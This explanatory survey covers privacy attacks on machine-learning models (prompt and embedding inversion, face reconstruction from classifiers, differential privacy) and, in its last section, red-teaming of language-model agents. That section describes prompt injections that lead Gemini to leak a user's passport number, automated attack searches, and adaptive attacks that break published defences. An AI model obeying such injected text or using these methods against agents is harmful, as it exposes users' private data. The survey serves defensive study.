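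A phone can run the first few layers of a language model and leave the rest to a server, which receives activations instead of the user's prompt. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, found that in vision models, running more layers on the device does not by itself protect the input. In one model they could reconstruct the image accurately even from the final layer. Resistance to reconstruction rose sharply only where the activations stopped describing the particular image and mainly described its class. Splitting four models around that point gave over four times the reconstruction error of an early split.

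Language models that write text may never reach such a point, because they need information about which words the user wrote to continue the text. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on medical text after 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers. The attacker recovered between 80% and 85% of the tokens at each depth.

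The defence adversarially trains small networks called privacy adapters, one inserted after each of the language model's first four layers. The model's own layers stay frozen, because fine-tuning is expensive and to preserve what the model has already learned. Each adapter compresses a token's activation from 4,096 numbers to as few as 256, then expands it again. A decoder simulates the attacker by learning to identify the token at each position, while the adapters learn to make it fail without stopping the frozen model from predicting the next word. The decoder has about ten times as many parameters as the adapters and gets three updates for each of theirs.

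Adapters usually add a small correction to the activation and pass the sum on. Noorbakhsh et al. showed why this design cannot prevent inversion. If the correction changes more slowly than the activation, two different activations never produce the same sum, so no information is lost and a decoder can undo the correction. In their experiment, adapters of this type worked only against the decoder used in training, reducing its success to about 50%, while a new decoder trained on the finished system recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

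The team's own adapters replace the activation instead of adding to it. With a bottleneck of 256 numbers and equal weight on privacy and usefulness, they had these results on Llama 2:

| Type of text | Recovered without defence | Recovered by the training decoder | Recovered by a new decoder | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% | 50.8% | 63.4% | 33.7 → 90.1 |
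| Medical notes | 88.7% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 25.9 → 60.1 |
| Court cases | 96.7% | 51.2% | 53.8% | 7.8 → 11.9 |

The new decoder did only slightly better than the old one on two of the three, so these adapters do remove information. But more than half the tokens still leak, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, more than doubled on reviews and medical notes. In their comparison with rival defences, Noorbakhsh and colleagues list the lower figures of about 51%, which match those of the decoder used in training.

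The share of recovered tokens does not show which ones leaked. In one airline review, the attacker recovered the airline's name and the praise for its staff but got the route code wrong. Common words are easier to recover than rare ones, which helps protect a secret such as a flight number, but less so when the surrounding sentence reveals it.

The team also derived an upper limit on any attacker's success from the width of the bottleneck, but at the widths they used, the limit is too loose to guarantee any protection. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 15 bits, which 256 numbers can easily hold. The protection comes from training, and the evidence for it is that the decoders the team tried failed.

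### Obfuscated prompts and stored embeddings

Many defences for language models obfuscate the prompt before it leaves the user's device, rather than using adversarial training. They may, for example, secretly renumber the vocabulary, mix the embeddings of similar words, replace words with near-synonyms or add noise. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) attacked nine of these defences in *DeepInvert*.

Earlier attackers imitated the defence on their own text and trained a decoder on the results. This often failed because the real user's secret settings differed from those in the imitation. DeepInvert also trains on the obfuscated prompts the server has received, without access to their original text. A word's obfuscated embedding may be far from the original, but its relations to other words mostly survive, since the server's model depends on them. The decoder uses those relations to adjust to the real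 data.

ObfusLM, one of the strongest of these defences, renumbers the vocabulary and mixes embeddings. DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of the tokens in film reviews protected by ObfusLM, compared with 26.2% for the best previous attack. On protected medical questions sent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it recovered 80.4%, compared with 45.7%. These results show how quickly a defence's measured resistance can become obsolete when someone invents a better decoder, and adversarially trained defences face the same risk. They are not evidence against the reconstruction game, because ObfusLM's developers never trained it against a decoder.

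Embeddings in a search database are similarly exposed, as Elaasar and Lopes showed with commercial services. Zhou and colleagues describe several defences, including Eguard, which passes embeddings through an extra network trained to reduce their mutual information with the text. Eguard cut the attacker's recovery to about 4% while keeping over 98% of the embeddings' usefulness on tests such as search and summarisation. A much simpler method overwrites the first number of each embedding with a code for the text's language. On a standard search benchmark, this cut the overlap between the original and recovered text from 61.6 to 4.7 on a 100-point scale without changing search quality. But one number out of hundreds can hold very little of the text, so this defence probably disrupts an existing decoder rather than removing information. It was also far weaker on multilingual models.

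### What differential privacy guarantees

Unlike these defences, differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a record whatever decoder they use. Let M be a training procedure that involves randomness, and let A and B be two training sets that differ in a single record. M is differentially private if, for every set R of possible trained models,

```
P[ M(A) is in R ]  ≤  e^ε · P[ M(B) is in R ]  +  δ
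```

and the same holds with A and B exchanged. Here ε is the privacy budget, which has nothing to do with the perturbation budget of an evasion attack, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, anything an attacker might conclude from the model is at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would have been without the record. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, which is a weak promise on paper.

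In the usual method, the developer computes the gradient for every example separately at each training step, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds up all the gradients, and adds random noise to the total. This limits each example's effect on the parameters to an amount the noise can hide.

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to individual records, but a developer may need to protect a person who appears in many of them. Suppose a face recogniser is trained on 50 photographs of one person, and each counts as a record. The guarantee for all 50 together has a budget of 50ε. With ε = 1, this gives a factor of e^50, which is too large to impose any meaningful limit. An attacker may then learn what the person looks like, even though no single photograph had much effect on the model. The developer could count all of a person's photographs as one record, but this would require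 much more noise. Zhou and colleagues note that differential privacy does not hide the overall distribution of the training data, and that in practice it may not prevent the reconstruction of a class unless the model becomes substantially less useful.

Differentially private training can work well against the extraction of memorised text. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a secret in a language model's training text and measured the secret's exposure, which rises by one each time the number of guesses needed to find it halves. Dropout, early stopping and other standard ways of preventing memorisation left the exposure unchanged. Differentially private training lowered it from 31.0 to 2.8 and raised the model's test loss by 8%.

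To protect prompts sent to the finished model, the user's device has to add noise to what it sends, and differential privacy then compares two possible prompts instead of two training sets. This noise harms the model's output much more, because a single prompt has no other records to help mask it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested plain noise, without a formal guarantee, on medical text. A small amount still let the attacker recover 68.7% of the tokens. A larger amount reduced that to 26.7%, but raised perplexity from 17.3 to 4,222, which made the model useless.

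The label "differential privacy" can also mislead. Seven of the nine defences in the DeepInvert study use some form of it, and Huang and colleagues recovered 73.5% of the tokens with ObfusLM set to ε = 0.1. If that ε were a guarantee for each word, an attacker could do barely better than guessing from a knowledge of English, so it must refer to something weaker. Some of the defences that add noise to embeddings did limit recovery while remaining useful for classifying whole sentences. Deciding whether a review is positive takes very little of the information in its embeddings, so the noise can destroy most of the rest without preventing classification.

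## How training against evasion affects the leakage of training data

Training an image classifier against evasion makes it ignore faint patterns that an attacker can easily alter and rely more on patterns that people can see. Visible patterns also make a reconstructed face recognisable, so making a face recogniser harder to fool may expose the people in its training set. Several experiments since 2019 have found this effect. However, its size depends heavily on how researchers measure leakage, and in the most recent experiments leakage rises by one reasonable measure and falls by another.

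### Reconstructing a face from a classifier

According to *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the first model inversion attack inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin. Attacks on face recognisers followed in 2015. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method that attackers now use on deep networks, which is to search through an image generator's outputs.

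A generator G turns a list of numbers z, the latent vector, into a picture. To reconstruct the face of person c, the attacker adjusts z until the target classifier T assigns the picture to that person:

```
choose z to minimise   loss( T(G(z)), c )
```

Most of the experiments below use the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), which Struppek and colleagues published in 2022. It samples starting vectors, adjusts them using the target classifier's gradient, and selects the best of the resulting faces. Computing the gradient requires white-box access. The generator's training photographs show other people, so anything specific to the chosen person must come from the classifier.

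The target classifier is unreliable for evaluating the results because the search has already tuned the faces to score well on it. Researchers therefore train a separate classifier, the evaluator, on real photographs of the same people, usually using an Inception-v3 network. AttAcc@1 is the share of reconstructed faces for which the evaluator's top prediction is the chosen person. Random guessing among the 530 people in FaceScrub would score about 0.2%.

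Another measure uses FaceNet, a network that turns faces into lists of numbers that are close together for pictures of the same person. The face distance is measured between a reconstruction and the nearest training photograph of the chosen person, so a lower value means more leakage.

### Features that people can and cannot see

A feature is any pattern in an image that helps to predict its label. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that many features are non-robust. Non-robust features predict the label correctly on new photographs, but people cannot see them, and a tiny change to the image can make them indicate the wrong label. The faint clues in Tsipras and colleagues' argument about accuracy are non-robust features. Robust features, such as the shape of a jaw, survive small changes and usually mean something to a person. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue in *Reducing Information Dependency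 Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that a model's mix of robust and non-robust features largely determines how well an attacker can reconstruct faces from it.

Suppose a classifier's score for one person is 2 times the strength of a visible feature, the jaw, plus 0.1 times the strength of each of 3,000 faint patterns. An attacker who searches over pixels takes a gradient step of size 0.1, which raises the jaw by 0.2 and each faint pattern by 0.01. The score rises by 3.4, and 3.0 of that comes from changes nobody can see. If adversarial training has reduced the weights of the faint patterns to zero, the attacker has to raise the jaw by 1.7 to get the same increase in score. That is more than eight times as much as before, and the picture starts to look like the person.

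An attacker who uses a generator can change a picture only into others that the generator can produce. Peng and colleagues found in 2025 that inversion works better when more of the target model's gradient points toward such changes. Much of an ordinary classifier's gradient concerns faint patterns that the generator cannot reproduce, while more of a robust classifier's gradient concerns eyes, noses and jaws, which a face generator can easily change.

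In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) measured this alignment on a scale where 1 means that the generator could follow the gradient completely. An undefended FaceScrub model scored 0.14, and two adversarially trained ones scored 0.42 and 0.39. Plotted as images, the gradients of the adversarially trained models clearly showed the outlines of facial features. But alignment predicted leakage poorly across a wider set of models, so it is at best part of the explanation.

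### Early experiments on inversion

In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) compared two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with one trained against attacks of up to 10/255. They started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to raise the score for a class such as "bird". An ordinary network classified the image as a bird within three steps, but the image was a mass of repeating patterns. The network trained against attacks took 1,136 steps, and its image looked like a single bird.

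The class scores suggest that a search for the highest score on an ordinary network finds meaningless patterns first, because they score far higher than anything resembling a bird. On the ordinary network, real training images scored 11 on average, the "bird" reconstructed from that network scored 150, and the reconstruction from the robust network scored only 21. Mejia and colleagues also tried a generator, but on the ordinary networks it learned to add a little noise that fooled the classifier.

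The team judged the pictures mostly by eye. They also measured each picture's distance in pixel values from the training image most similar to it according to the attacked network. This distance averaged 82 for the robust network and 97 and 133 for the ordinary ones. Another weakness of the comparison is that the robust network trained for twice as many passes through the data, with a different learning rate, so robustness was not the only difference. The team acknowledged that a picture of a typical bird with a blue neck need not expose any particular photograph. The attack mostly failed to reveal details that varied within a class, such as the backgrounds of dog pictures.

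### Membership inference is a different risk

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) asked whether adversarial training makes it easier to tell whose data was in the training set. The min-max formula is meant to make the model's answers stable around every image, but the developer can enforce this only around training images. A network with enough capacity becomes much more stable around those images than around others. An attacker can exploit this by altering a candidate image within ε to raise the model's error. If the model still assigns high confidence to the correct label, the image was probably in the training set.

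These are their results on CIFAR-10, where half of the candidates were training images and guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Training method | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on attacked test images | Membership guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| PGD | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| TRADES | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

The membership figures somewhat favor the attacker, because Song and colleagues chose the confidence threshold that worked best. All six robust training methods they tested increased the risk, including three that certify robustness. But TRADES leaked noticeably less than PGD, even though the two were equally robust on test images. The excess leakage therefore seems to come from the gap in performance between training and test images rather than from robustness itself. Developers can reduce that gap.

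Later work supports this reading. In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020), Hayes proved for a simple kind of data that adversarial training can raise or lower the risk of membership inference, depending on ε and the size of the training set. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compares several adversarial training methods on three datasets and finds that the more robust models do not necessarily leak more. It also reports that a larger ε can expose even an image that required little memorisation, perhaps because fitting every altered version of an image makes the model more sensitive to that image.

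Lower membership risk would not necessarily make faces harder to reconstruct, because reconstruction depends much less on memorising individual photographs. Torp and colleagues showed this with two unusual models. They trained the first on faces with randomly shuffled names, so that it could succeed only by memorising each photograph. It got 99.6% of its training set right, but PPA failed on it, with an average face distance of 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a model trained on the correct names. Shuffling had left no consistent face behind any name for the attack to reconstruct.

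For the second model, they deleted the same 97.8% of pixels from every training image. The model still recognised 91.0% of test faces. PPA reached an AttAcc@1 of 59.2% against it, compared with 63.4% against an ordinary model with about the same accuracy. The few remaining pixels were enough to tell people apart, and the attacker's generator filled in the rest of each face. A defence that only prevents a model from storing its training images would therefore do little against this attack.

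### Robustness as a predictor of leakage

Torp and colleagues then examined three published defences against inversion. MID and BiDO penalise statistical dependence between the images and the model's internal values, while TL-DMI uses the private photographs to adjust only the later layers of an existing model. Their inventors expected all three to work by limiting how much private information the model absorbs. But BiDO did not lower the dependence measure it penalises, and when the team adjusted BiDO so that the measure fell, AttAcc@1 was still 81.5%.

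What did fall along with leakage was robustness. At the usual budget of 8/255 nearly every model had a robust accuracy of zero, so the team used much smaller budgets. The largest, 0.0025, is about two-thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale. These are results for a 152-layer network on FaceScrub:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | AttAcc@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
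| BiDO | 92.8% | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 77.0% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Across 18 models, a formula based on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy at three tiny perturbation budgets predicted AttAcc@1 closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952 (1 would be a perfect fit). Clean accuracy added almost nothing once the formula included robust accuracy. However, 18 models are few for a formula with four predictors, and none of them was adversarially trained, so the result provides little direct evidence about the effects of adversarial training.

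The formula also failed for defences that interfere with the attacker's gradient, such as negative label smoothing (NegLS), which makes the model overconfident. The NegLS model's robust accuracy at ε = 0.0005 was 76.9%, similar to the MID model's, but its AttAcc@1 was only 16.0%. Torp and colleagues had expected such exceptions, because a defence can obstruct one attack without changing the features the model uses.

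### Adversarial training in reverse

A correlation among existing defences could have many causes, so Torp and colleagues tried to change the features directly. They reversed adversarial training:

```
minimise over θ:   average of   loss(θ, x, y)
                                +  λ · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y′)
```

Here y′ is a wrong label, chosen at random for each image. Suppose x is a photograph of Anna and y′ is Ben. The inner step finds a tiny change δ that pushes the model towards answering "Ben". Ordinary adversarial training would teach the model to keep answering "Anna", but the reversed version teaches it to answer "Ben", so the model learns to treat the invisible pattern in δ as evidence for Ben. The first term keeps the model accurate on unaltered photographs, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

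The team trained ten networks and randomly chose half of them to receive the extra term. AttAcc@1 fell from 84% to 6.5%. In their main FaceScrub model, clean accuracy was 93.9% with the term and 95.8% without it. The term also caused extreme sensitivity to small changes. At ε = 0.00001, or about one four-hundredth of a colour step, robust accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.9%.

Because the assignment was random, the extra term must have caused the drop in AttAcc@1, but the experiment is less conclusive about how. Training a model to react to invisible patterns might remove visible features from it, as Torp and colleagues argue. It might instead only make the gradient that PPA follows less useful, similar to gradient masking in defences against evasion. Testing the model with a different attack could distinguish these explanations.

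### Stronger attacks on the same defences

The same three people, Smith and colleagues, supplied such attacks. They also filled the earlier study's main gap by including adversarially trained models. They tested 13 kinds of model: nine with inversion defences (counting reversed adversarial training), one undefended, two adversarially trained with different budgets, and one trained with MixUp, a common technique that blends pairs of training images. They trained each kind with two network designs on two sets of celebrity photographs, for a total of 52 models.

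The published formula performed poorly on models outside the original set, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317. It predicted much more leakage from the adversarially trained models and from NegLS than PPA found. Either the relationship held only for a few defences, or PPA was missing leakage in the others.

To find out, Smith and colleagues replaced PPA's loss function and made its steps ten times larger. They tried two new loss functions, one inspired by NegLS itself, and left the generator and the target models unchanged. These are the AttAcc@1 figures for the 152-layer network on FaceScrub:

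| Model | Standard PPA | Strongest of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.01 | 67.6% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.031 | 43.0% | 63.2% |
| Reversed adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS had looked like one of the best defences available, but most of its apparent protection disappeared after two simple changes to the attack: a different loss and a higher learning rate. Its inventors had tried each change separately, but never both together. Trap-MID trains the model to respond to a hidden trigger for each person, so that the attacker's search finds the trigger instead of the face. Under the strongest attack, the model trained with Trap-MID leaked more than the undefended model did under the standard attack.

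Defences against evasion went through the same cycle of good results followed by adaptive attacks. The new attacks are only weakly adaptive, since Smith and colleagues applied the same few changes to every model. An attacker who studied one defence closely might do better. These changes also weakened IF-GMI, a newer method that also adjusts the generator's intermediate values, against most models. Its AttAcc@1 on the undefended model fell from 97.6% to at most 90.8%, although on NegLS it rose from 8.7% to 53.2%.

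Reversed adversarial training was the only defence on FaceScrub to withstand all three versions of PPA, and IF-GMI reached only 7.1% against it. These results make it less likely that its low leakage is due to a spoiled gradient, though they cover only three versions of one attack and one closely related attack.

### Two evaluators and opposite rankings

Adversarial training appears to protect privacy when measured by the standard AttAcc@1. The undefended model scores 82.3%, while the two adversarially trained models score 67.6% and, with the larger budget, 43.0%. Mejia and colleagues found the opposite effect.

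Smith and colleagues suspected the evaluator. An Inception network with ordinary training relies partly on non-robust features, and so does an undefended target. A reconstruction from that target may contain invisible patterns that the evaluator accepts as evidence of identity, even if the face looks wrong to a person. The same evaluator may also undervalue a face with the right visible features but without those patterns. The team therefore trained a second Inception network adversarially, with ε = 0.031, and used it to score exactly the same pictures:

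| Model | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | Face distance, standard PPA | Face distance, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 | 0.712 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 | 0.829 |

The order reverses with the robust evaluator, and the undefended model leaks about half as often as the adversarially trained ones. The reversal held in all four combinations of network and dataset. Under the strongest attack on each model, the model with the smaller training budget scored 5 to 21 points higher on the robust evaluator than the undefended one.

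The robust evaluator could also be biased. It was trained on the same kind of attacks as the adversarially trained targets, so it probably relies on similar features and may favour faces that exaggerate them. It is also slightly less accurate on real photographs, at 93.3% on FaceScrub compared with 96.9% for the standard evaluator, and 83.4% compared with 91.2% on CelebA. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth, and regard the disagreement as a sign of how much the usual figures depend on the arbitrary choice of evaluator.

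Face distance only partly supports the robust evaluator. Under standard PPA, reconstructions from the model trained with ε = 0.01 are closest to the real photographs, which agrees with that evaluator. Under the strongest attack, the undefended model's reconstructions are closest. The model trained with ε = 0.031 has the most distant reconstructions in both cases, although the robust evaluator identifies nine in ten of them. FaceNet, which measures these distances, is also a neural network and has its own biases.

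People would be the obvious judges of leakage, but none of the study's five leakage measures involves them, and their judgements can differ widely from a classifier's. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier attack whose reconstructed faces were good enough to reveal identities, though classifiers recognised fewer than 2% of them. That attack trained a decoder to minimise the average error per pixel, which can leave out small details that classifiers depend on. A leak can therefore be serious even when AttAcc@1 is low, so the 43.0% in the table is weak evidence that adversarial training protects anyone.

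### How far the relationship extends

Smith and colleagues refitted the formula on 16 models, covering only the undefended case and the three original defences, and used it to predict leakage in 32 others:

| Attack and evaluator | Pseudo-R² on the other models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula, standard PPA and evaluator | 0.317 | 34 points |
| Refitted, standard PPA and evaluator | 0.598 | 28 points |
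| Refitted, strongest attack | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Refitted, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Refitted, both changes | 0.740 | 16 points |

They conclude that the trade-off between privacy and robustness is general and that weak tests had obscured it. The improvement in fit from stronger attacks supports this conclusion, because it does not depend on the choice of evaluator. The improvement from the robust evaluator is harder to interpret, because the adversarially trained models are by far the most robust in the set. An evaluator that favours their reconstructions would improve the fit even if the relationship were weaker than it looks. Refitting alone also produced the largest single rise in pseudo-R², so the original coefficients were partly specific to the models they were fitted to.

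An error of 16 points allows large exceptions. TL-DMI and Trap-MID are almost equally robust on FaceScrub, both scoring zero at ε = 0.0005 and about 85% at ε = 0.00001. Yet under the strongest attack, AttAcc@1 is 45.9% for TL-DMI and 87.3% for Trap-MID, and Trap-MID's score is also nearly twice as high on the robust evaluator. A model can evidently be easy to fool and still leak badly. More adversarial training also does not always mean more leakage, since the model with the larger training budget scores lower on both evaluators than the one with the smaller budget.

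Adversarial training probably makes faces easier to reconstruct. Mejia and colleagues, a separate group, found an effect in the same direction using a much cruder attack, and the account of visible features explains both results. But the modern evidence comes from one group, which reused many of its own trained models in its second study, and the evidence that the effect is large depends on one choice of evaluator.

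### What is at stake for a developer

These results concern classifiers in which each class is a person. For a file identifier such as Magika, the same attack would at best produce a typical PDF, which isn't secret. The attacker in these experiments also has access to the model's parameters and a good generator for the right kind of image. Without the parameters, an attacker has to estimate the gradient or search without it, as Fang and colleagues explain. A company that keeps its face recogniser's parameters private is therefore at less risk than one that publishes them or ships them in a phone.

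Adversarial training also helps less in this setting than on CIFAR-10. The FaceScrub model trained with ε = 0.031 correctly classified only 12.8% of faces attacked at that budget. Its accuracy against changes of 0.0025 was 84.8%, compared with 5.4% for the undefended model. But such changes are smaller than one colour step, and real attackers can make larger ones.

The same consideration makes reversed adversarial training seem less reckless. An undefended face recogniser already fails on every image at ε = 0.031, so a developer who never intended to train against evasion loses little protection against an attacker with that budget by using it. The loss is greater for a door lock or a border gate, where an impostor gains directly from being misidentified and the developer would want as much robustness as possible.

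A developer might try to train against evasion and reconstruction at once by adding a penalty for successful reconstructions to the min-max formula. If robustness and reconstruction both depend on visible features, the two parts of that loss would conflict. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without a matching drop in robustness.

Differential privacy may not avoid the conflict either. Torp and colleagues cite two 2021 studies in which differentially private training made models easier to evade, and one 2023 study in which private models could also be robust.

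## How adversarially trained models fare against red teams

Developers who test their own defences also choose the attacks, so they can easily miss ones that would work. A red team's job is to find those attacks. Google and OpenAI have described how they turn a red team's findings into training data for agents that read email and web pages. Outside researchers have attacked many models, sometimes with the help of hundreds of contestants, and every model failed at least occasionally. Published attack success rates range from below 1% to 100%, partly because testers gave attackers very different numbers of attempts and counted success in different ways.

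### From a finding to a retrained model

Testers at Google DeepMind found the first working injections against Gemini by hand (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). In a typical attack, an email or calendar invitation contains text telling Gemini to send the attacker something private from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or what else the user has been discussing.

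The team first has to reproduce the finding, because a language model can respond differently each time, so one success may be luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from a public competition, many did not work reliably even on the model they had originally broken. Google therefore writes 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario, each with a different invented passport number. It then tests one fixed attack text on 500 conversations that the attacker did not practise on, and reports the share in which the text succeeds. The attacker may have used thousands of queries to find the text, but gets only one try at each conversation. This suits the case Google worries about most, in which someone prepares an attack once and sends it to many people.

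Next, the team generates variants. One search program, Actor-Critic, has a language model write injections in ordinary prose and revise them using a critic's suggestions. Another, Beam Search, adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the attack more likely to work. Both use the probabilities that Gemini assigns to its output, which outsiders can sometimes estimate. A third, a version of TAP, uses only Gemini's responses. In every scenario, at least one of the three succeeded in over 70% of test conversations against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. Finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10. A fourth program takes the successful injections as examples and writes thousands more in different styles and settings, mainly for use in training.

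The training data also needs correct responses, so Google warns Gemini in the prompt not to reveal private information and keeps the responses in which the attack failed. Another model then checks that each response does only what the user asked, such as summarising the email. Training Gemini on its own answers, as Meta-SecAlign did with Llama, reduces the risk of damaging its other abilities. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning to train it against attacks.

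Google then tested the new model, without the extra safeguards in its products. It began with 1,799 prompts containing attacks saved from the work on Gemini 2.0, using five tools that the training had left out. They had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and succeeded 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The team then ran the three searches again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
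|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The training examples included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar. Beam Search almost stopped working in both settings, but TAP still succeeded in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. TAP needed only 2,160 queries to find its best text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that testing with the saved attacks alone would have made Gemini 2.5 seem more robust than it was.

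The average fall across the six comparisons is 47 percentage points. Adversarial training may not account for all of it, because the two models differ in many other ways. Some of those differences may even have helped the attacker. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, and they suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability limited its gains against injections in ordinary prose. The training did not noticeably harm the model's usefulness. On a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models at launch.

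A thorough test needs both fresh and saved attacks, because the fresh ones are not always stronger. Before the retraining, Google's team had tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with each of the three attacks. In 8 of the 24 combinations, texts the attacker had optimised against the undefended model worked better than texts optimised against the defended one. Shi and colleagues suspect an effect like gradient masking.

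### Release and monitoring

Fortune (2025) reported that users were posting prompt injections that worked on OpenAI's Atlas browser soon after its launch in October 2025. One showed that a web page could tamper with the user's clipboard through the agent.

Two months later, OpenAI announced that it had retrained the agent in response to a new class of injections that its automated attacker had found. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. The company also studies records of successful attacks for problems outside the model, and may change its monitoring or the safety instructions it places in the agent's context. It can release these changes to users without waiting for a new model.

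If OpenAI's monitoring finds outsiders using a new technique on its products, the company can imitate the technique, look for variants and train against them. However, the announcement gives no success rates from before and after the December update, so it doesn't show how much safer users became.

### Slower attackers, and attackers who retrain

In 2022 Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to reject story passages in which someone gets hurt. They paid contractors to find violent passages that the classifier missed, trained it on those, and asked the contractors to try again. The training raised the average time needed to find a failure from 13 minutes to 26 with a tool that suggested edits, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. It did not reduce accuracy on ordinary passages, but the contractors still found failures.

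In 2024 Tseng and colleagues studied Go programs that play far better than any human but lose to an odd strategy involving circular groups of stones. They tried training a program on hand-made examples of such positions, training it over several rounds against new attackers, and changing its network design. Some of these defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three defended programs in most games, usually with another version of the circular strategy. Go ought to be an easy case for the defender, since the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place stones, whereas someone attacking an email agent can write anything.

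### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Many published defences for language models had never been tested against attackers who retrained. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them against such attackers. Three of the 12 change the model by training: StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which target prompt injection, and circuit breakers, which target jailbreaks. The other nine use prompts, filters or secret tests.

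The team assumed that attackers know how a defence works and have plenty of computing power. They attacked StruQ and circuit breakers with a model they trained by reinforcement learning. This model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. After every attempt it received a score that used the probabilities the defended model gave to the attacker's preferred output. They attacked Meta-SecAlign with a search in which a language model rewrites earlier injections, using up to 800 queries for each of 80 agent tasks from AgentDojo.

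| Defence | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Trained by reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Circuit breakers | Trained by reinforcement learning | 100% on HarmBench |
| Meta-SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | Search with up to 800 queries | 96% on AgentDojo |

All three results allow the attacker many attempts, so they are not comparable with success rates for single attempts. The number of queries gives a fairer idea of what the training achieved. The search needed a median of 14 queries to find its first success against the undefended Llama model and 37 against Meta-SecAlign. The training therefore increased the attacker's effort about two and a half times, which is close to what Ziegler and colleagues found with people. The attack is still easy, since a program can make 37 queries in minutes.

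Replayed attacks succeeded far less often than the search. In these tests, AgentDojo's fixed injection succeeded only 5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and never against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, to which the team had added no defence. The search broke GPT-5 Mini on 75% of tasks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on fixed or weak attacks fails, and that only training against attacks optimised during the training itself has produced meaningful robustness. Their results support the first claim, but they don't test the second on language models, because none of the three trained defences searches for attacks on the current model during training. SecPO does search for such attacks, and it later resisted adaptive attackers far better, though its own developers ran those tests.

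The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. People collectively succeeded on all 29, while the program succeeded on 69%. Much of that lead came from hundreds of people being able to try each task, while the program had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Automated attackers have improved since then, and GPT-Red easily outperformed people in OpenAI's later comparison.

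### The public competitions

Competitions show what many attackers can do with ordinary access to a model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest competition of 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it for a month and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately and could revise their attacks. Automated judges scored the results, and participants could appeal to experts from government AI institutes.

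The participants broke every model on every type of target behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, for an overall rate of 12.7%. The overall rate is a share of user sessions, each of which may include several attempts. Dividing the roughly 62,000 successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, so a company could quote either 12.7% or 3.4% for the same competition.

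Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models. The models failed on between 20% and 60% of target behaviours after one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them after ten. Larger and more capable models were not consistently more robust, and giving a model more time to reason made little or no difference.

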